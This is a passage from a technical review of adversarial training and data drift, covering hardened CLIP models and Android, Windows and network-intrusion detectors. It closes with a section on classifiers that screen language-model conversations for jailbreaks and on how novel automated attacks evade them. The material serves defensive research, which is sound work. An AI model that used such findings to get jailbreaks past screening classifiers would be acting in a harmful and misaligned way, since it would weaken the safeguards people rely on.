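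However, the ratio can also vary among ordinary models. Taori and colleagues found that accuracies on the two test sets lay close to a straight line only after conversion to log-odds. Suppose a shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by four. A model with 80 percent accuracy falls to 50 percent, a ratio of 0.63, while a model with 50 percent accuracy falls to 20 percent, a ratio of 0.40. Some of the lower ratio on ObjectNet could therefore result from lower initial accuracy alone. The background tests are better evidence for the explanation because they change the background and keep the object.

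### Noise and other corruptions

Hardening does protect against some non-malicious changes, such as random noise. Random changes to many features largely cancel out in a linear classifier, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that the same is true of networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the input. If $d$ is the length of the shortest change that makes such a classifier fail on an input with $D$ features, random noise typically needs a length proportional to $\sqrt{D}\,d$ to do the same. Hardening that doubles $d$ therefore roughly doubles the noise that the classifier can tolerate.

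This guarantee covers noise in random directions. Fog, a new camera or a different background alters many pixels together. Researchers have no exact description of the changes these can produce, so they cannot calculate a worst case.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested networks on 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and compression. An ordinary network classified 74.6 percent of corrupted CIFAR10 images correctly. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7 percent with an L∞ budget and 83.4 percent with an L2 budget, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. This is a clear gain in relative robustness as defined above.

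The gain depended on a small budget. Letting each pixel change by one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 gave the 82.7 percent, while the more common budget of eight steps gave 73.8 percent, slightly below ordinary training. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports that accuracy on almost all corruptions fell once the budget exceeded one or two steps. Some earlier studies may have found no benefit because they used models with budgets suited to resisting attacks. But engineers who do not know which corruptions to expect would struggle to choose a suitable budget, since clean accuracy was highest with no hardening.

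The benefit almost disappeared on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5 to 48.4 percent with the better of the two budgets. Hardening also made the CIFAR10 networks less accurate on images with fog or low contrast, which affect the whole image. Kireev and colleagues got better results on the small images with a simpler method, adding random noise to half of the training images, which brought accuracy on corrupted images to 85.0 percent. The comparison favours that method somewhat, because the test corruptions include the same kind of noise.

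Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* that hardening helped with natural differences between recordings. The losses seen on photographs may therefore not occur with every kind of data.

### Image-text models since 2024

Recent work has moved from ImageNet classifiers to models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained on.

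CLIP shows that a model can cope with natural shifts and still have almost no resistance to attacks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had effective robustness on natural shifts and, except on ImageNetV2, relative robustness too. They had no such advantage on synthetic shifts or under attack. In tests reported in *R-TPT* (2025), an attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1 percent.

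This makes CLIP a good subject for testing whether hardening damages a model's existing natural robustness. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, compared the original CLIP with two hardened versions. They made both by fine-tuning CLIP, or training it further, on images attacked with a budget of one brightness step. One version used labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other a million captioned images from the web. The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, in percent.

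| Test images | Original CLIP | Hardened on ImageNet | Hardened on web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| ObjectNet | 33.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Average of the four shifts | 41.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

The version hardened on ImageNet gained two points of accuracy on ImageNet but lost accuracy on all four shifts, by 9 points on average. Low clean performance cannot explain this loss, though it might explain the losses of the older hardened networks. The budget was as small as the one that worked best against corruptions, so a small budget does not always prevent the harm. Hardening did raise average accuracy under attack on the four shifts, from 2.9 percent to about 20 percent.

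Larger perturbation budgets appear to reduce accuracy more. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that two other methods of hardening CLIP lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 45 and 50 points. ImageNet-A probably exaggerates the general effect. The original CLIP does unusually well on it, and among the ordinary networks that Taori and colleagues tested, small differences in ImageNet accuracy accompanied large differences in ImageNet-A accuracy.

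The cause of these losses is less certain than their size. *Double Visual Defense* attributes them to fine-tuning on too narrow a set of images and recommends hardening a model from the start on varied data. Xing and colleagues likewise suspect that their version trained on ImageNet had partly memorised that collection. But their version trained on a million web images did only 0.6 points better on the four shifts, so varied images alone did not prevent the losses, at least at that scale.

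*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, without attacks, also reduced CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, although a significant part remained. The comparison by Xing and colleagues doesn't include a version fine-tuned on the same images without attacks. Such a version would probably have lost some of the 9 points too, and only the rest of the loss would count against adversarial training.

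## What drift and retraining do to robustness already gained

An adversarially trained classifier can become easier to attack even if attackers learn nothing new. Training fits its decision boundary to the data of one period. Later examples may lie closer to that boundary, so smaller alterations can cause errors. Retraining on the later examples may not restore the lost robustness.

### How drift could make attacks easier

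Suppose a detector flags an app as malware if its score is above 5, and an attacker can lower the score by at most 1. Five malicious apps from the training year score 6.1, 6.5, 6.9, 7.3 and 7.7, so the detector catches all of them, even under attack. A new version of the operating system then retires a function that malware used, which lowers every score by the same amount.

| Drift | Caught without an attack | Caught under attack | Attack success rate |
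|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| Scores fall by 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| Scores fall by 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |

When the scores have fallen by 1, clean performance is still perfect, but the attacker can now disguise three of the five apps. An engineer who monitors only clean performance would not see the problem.

Drift can also do damage without making attacks any easier. If three of the apps fell to a score of 2 and the others stayed at 7.3 and 7.7, the detector would catch two of the five with or without an attack. Adversarial accuracy, the share of examples classified correctly under attack, would fall to 40 percent, exactly as it does when all the scores fall by 1. But the attack success rate would stay at zero. If an attack never corrects a mistake by accident, the measures are related by

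$$\text{adversarial accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

A fall in adversarial accuracy indicates weaker protection only if it is larger than the fall in clean accuracy alone would cause.

A hardened classifier still has this problem. Suppose it gives the right answer for every alteration of an old example up to size $B$. If drift has already moved the example by $d$, the guarantee covers only attacks up to size $B-d$, because the two changes can add up. If engineers chose $B$ with only attackers in mind, it leaves no allowance for drift. The $B-d$ limit is a worst case, since drift can also move an example away from the boundary, as the new mail program did in the toy spam filter. But Angioni and colleagues found with Drebin that real malware sometimes approaches the boundary gradually.

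### Android detectors from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* offers the distance to the boundary as a plausible explanation for its results on KronoDroid. This dataset describes about 78,000 apps run on real phones and 64,000 run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The researchers used 166 static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count the app's calls to the operating system while it runs. They sorted the apps by the year of their last update and trained detectors in three ways:

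- **Same-year:** train on part of one year's apps and test on the rest.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on other years without updating the detector.
- **Expanding-window:** train on all the apps up to a certain year and test on later ones.

The seven types of classifier were random forests, gradient-boosted trees, nearest neighbours and four kinds of neural network. The researchers attacked them with FGSM, limiting how many features it could change, and measured how far adversarial accuracy fell below its same-year level, which they call RobustDrop.

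Without updates, RobustDrop tended to grow with the number of years between training and testing. The rank correlation, which is 1 when one quantity always rises with the other, was 0.76 for static features and 0.68 for dynamic features on the emulator, and 0.69 and 0.56 on real phones. The reported p-values are consistent with 13 data points, so each correlation was probably computed from one median for each gap from 0 to 12 years. Only a detector trained on apps from 2008 can have a 12-year gap, and detectors trained on the earliest years had the largest losses, so it is hard to separate the effect of a long gap from any weakness in the early training data.

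The correlations also do not show that attacks became easier, because RobustDrop includes losses of clean accuracy. The table gives the study's summary figures for real phones, in percent.

| Features | Training data | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | One year | 78.2 | 77.3 | 0.2 |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 69.3 | 66.6 | 2.6 |
| Dynamic | Latest three years | 68.8 | 67.5 | 1.5 |
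| Static | One year | 86.1 | 59.6 | 18.2 |
| Static | All years so far | 87.4 | 61.5 | 23.6 |
| Static | Latest three years | 86.0 | 53.0 | 27.8 |

When the classifier used dynamic features and received no updates, the attack reversed only 0.2 percent of its correct answers, yet its adversarial accuracy was 16.9 points below its same-year level. Nearly all of that loss must have come from drift rather than the attack.

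Static features provide a better test because the attack often worked on them. The most direct measure is the attack success rate in the test year divided by the rate in the training year. For detectors that were not updated, the median ratio was 1.02 on the emulator and 1.00 on real phones, so the attack typically reversed about the same share of correct answers after the drift as before it. But attack success rose for some detectors trained on early years, and in several cases adversarial accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy, as the boundary explanation predicts. The study supports the explanation for those cases but not as a general rule.

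The static losses cannot be divided exactly between drift and attack, because the summary figures do not fit the formula above. A clean accuracy of 86.1 percent and an attack success rate of 18.2 percent should give an adversarial accuracy of about 70 percent, but the reported figure is 59.6 percent. Presumably, the summary combines many detectors and years separately for each measure.

Retraining had mixed effects. With static features, training on all the years so far cut RobustDrop from 10.5 to 3.6 points on the emulator and from 9.6 to 1.4 on real phones. But adversarial accuracy on real phones rose by only 1.9 points, so most of the improvement apparently came from a lower same-year level. The researchers conclude that retraining also reduced attack success, but in their summary figures for static features, attack success rose from 18.2 to 23.6 percent on real phones and from 22.2 to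 25.6 percent on the emulator. It was even higher for detectors trained on only the latest three years. With dynamic features, retraining on all the years lowered clean accuracy by 9 points on real phones and 14 on the emulator. The researchers suggest that old data can dilute what a detector learns from recent apps.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers hardened none of the detectors, so the study measures how vulnerable ordinary detectors are as they age, not what happens to robustness gained through training. The researchers also designed the alterations against a simple linear model and transferred them to the seven classifiers. Attacks designed against each classifier directly would probably succeed more often. Nor did the researchers require the altered feature lists to correspond to working apps.

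A second attack, SPSA, provided almost no information about robustness. The researchers required every altered feature to keep a valid value, such as present or absent for a permission and a whole number for a count. These rules cancelled 97 to 100 percent of the changes in three of the four combinations of device and features, and 43 percent in the fourth. The attack success rate was zero in all four, but the paper rightly warns against treating this as evidence of robustness.

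*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024) found a similarly uneven pattern in 48 detectors that look for intrusions in network traffic. One comparison covered 8 days and the other 4 years. Altering malicious traffic lowered detection under drift, but some alterations raised it. The simulated attackers could not see the detector and did not know that drift had weakened it, so they may have pushed traffic that had already drifted past the detector's boundary back over it.

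### Hardened image classifiers on shifted data

Image classifiers provide more direct evidence that a change in the data can reduce a hardened model's robustness. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 robust models, most of them adversarially trained, on images that differed from the training data, including new pictures of the same classes and pictures with artificial noise, blur or fog. For models hardened on CIFAR10 with an L∞ budget, adversarial accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points.

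On shifted images, attacks succeeded more often even against the images that the models still classified correctly, as the boundary explanation predicts. The most robust of these CIFAR10 models had a clean accuracy of 93.3 percent and an adversarial accuracy of 70.8 percent on ordinary test images, compared with 76.0 and 44.5 percent on shifted images. By the formula above, the attack success rate against it rose from about 24 to 41 percent. For one of the least robust models, the rate rose from about 48 to 61 percent.

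Some protection remained. Models that were more robust on ordinary images were generally still more robust on shifted ones, although they also tended to lose more robustness. But none of the shifts is tied to a date, and artificial corruptions account for half of the combined score on shifted images. The benchmark shows that a change in the data can weaken this protection, but it doesn't measure how quickly drift would weaken it over time.

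### A Windows detector hardened at each update

McFadden and colleagues found that updating a malware detector through active learning could undo much of its hardening unless each update also included altered malware. Li and colleagues included altered programs when updating their drift-adapting Windows detector, and tested whether altering only programs from after the shift was enough or whether also altering earlier ones helped.

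The detector converts each program into an image. One part of its neural network extracts features from the image, a second classifies the program, and a third predicts whether the program is older or newer. Training favours features that make the third part fail, so that what the network learns from the plentiful labelled older programs also applies to newer ones. The technique is called adversarial domain adaptation, which is misleading here because the adversary is the third part of the network, not an attacker. On its own, the technique gave no protection against changes to the detector's numerical inputs.

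The older programs came from spring 2024, and each monthly update from July to November used 500 programs from the latest month. The researchers hardened some versions only on the latest programs and others on both sets. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five test months and three false-alarm settings. The large budget is four times the small one.

| Hardened against | Altered programs come from | Success of input attack, large budget | Success of file attack |
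|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 100% | 12.9% |
| Input changes, small budget | Latest month | 99.9% | 15.0% |
| Input changes, small budget | Spring and latest month | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| Input changes, large budget | Latest month | 79.5% | 14.1% |
| Input changes, large budget | Spring and latest month | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| File changes | Latest month | 100% | 5.1% |
| File changes | Spring and latest month | 100% | 3.2% |

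Older malware was very useful for hardening the detector against input changes. A small-budget attack succeeded 28.6 percent of the time against the version hardened only on the latest month, and 3.2 percent of the time against the version hardened on both periods. Training on altered spring malware evidently still helped months later. One likely reason is that 500 recent programs are too few to harden a large network by themselves.

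However, protection weakened sharply beyond the training budget. The version that held the small-budget attack to a 3.2 percent success rate failed in 75.9 percent of cases when the attack's budget was four times as large. If drift uses up part of the budget, as in the calculation above, a hardened detector might lose its protection just as abruptly, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

Against file changes, hardening on the latest month was nearly enough. Adding altered spring malware lowered attack success by only another 1.9 points because, according to Li and colleagues, successful file changes are specific to each program. The addition also greatly reduced clean detection and lengthened an update from 0.76 to 18.4 hours, compared with 0.24 hours for the unhardened detector. An engineer who hardens a detector every month therefore has to decide how much old data to attack again.

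Protection failed to carry over between the two attacks because the input attack changes all the pixels slightly, while the file attack changes a few small areas of the image. Hardening can increase an example's distance from the boundary in one direction without increasing it in another. The unhardened detector's low failure rate under the file attack was specific to its design. Li and colleagues attribute it to a network that responds mainly to overall patterns in the image, and the same attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against a detector that reads the program's bytes directly.

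These success rates may underestimate how often the attacks would work on malware in general. To compare the nine versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine had detected, which left between 54 and 541 programs for each month and false-alarm setting. This selection tends to exclude malware that the detectors only narrowly caught, which should be the easiest to disguise. The researchers also hardened each protected version afresh for every update and tested it only on the following month, so the results do not show how long its protection would have lasted without further hardening.

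### Classifiers that screen conversations with language models

Some classifiers screen messages to language models for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compiles 19,650 ordinary requests and 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023. The two groups are labelled separately, so false alarms on ordinary requests reflect changes in normal traffic, while missed jailbreaks reflect changes in attacks.

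The researchers trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. They plot the false positive rate for the same period but give no values, and say only that both error rates remained relatively low. The main decline they report is in detecting jailbreaks, so the effect of ordinary changes in user requests is uncertain.

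Retraining removed most of the decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the unchanged detector caught 95.8 percent of jailbreaks over the whole test period and 94.5 percent in the last month. Weekly retraining raised both figures to 99.7 percent. Over the whole period, retraining on the detector's own predictions worked as well as retraining on human labels.

Self-labelling depended on good initial training and frequent updates. A detector trained on one week of labelled data and retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. One trained on the same week but never retrained caught 95.5 percent, and one retrained monthly on human labels caught 99.8 percent.

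Even the retrained detector performed poorly on attacks unlike those in its data. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10 percent from one method and 14 percent from the other. Another defence, which checks whether the suspicious part of a prompt makes a model answer other questions known to be harmful, caught 51 and 79 percent. But it missed more jailbreaks than the retrained detector on the original dataset.

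The researchers did not harden the detector, so these results concern drift and retraining, not the loss of earlier hardening. The rate of change is partly simulated, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 prompt templates, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a website where users shared them. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. By the counterfactual test, these jailbreaks were not adversarial drift against this detector, because the people who wrote them were trying to get past the language models' safety training. Attackers who could study the detector might make its performance decline much faster.
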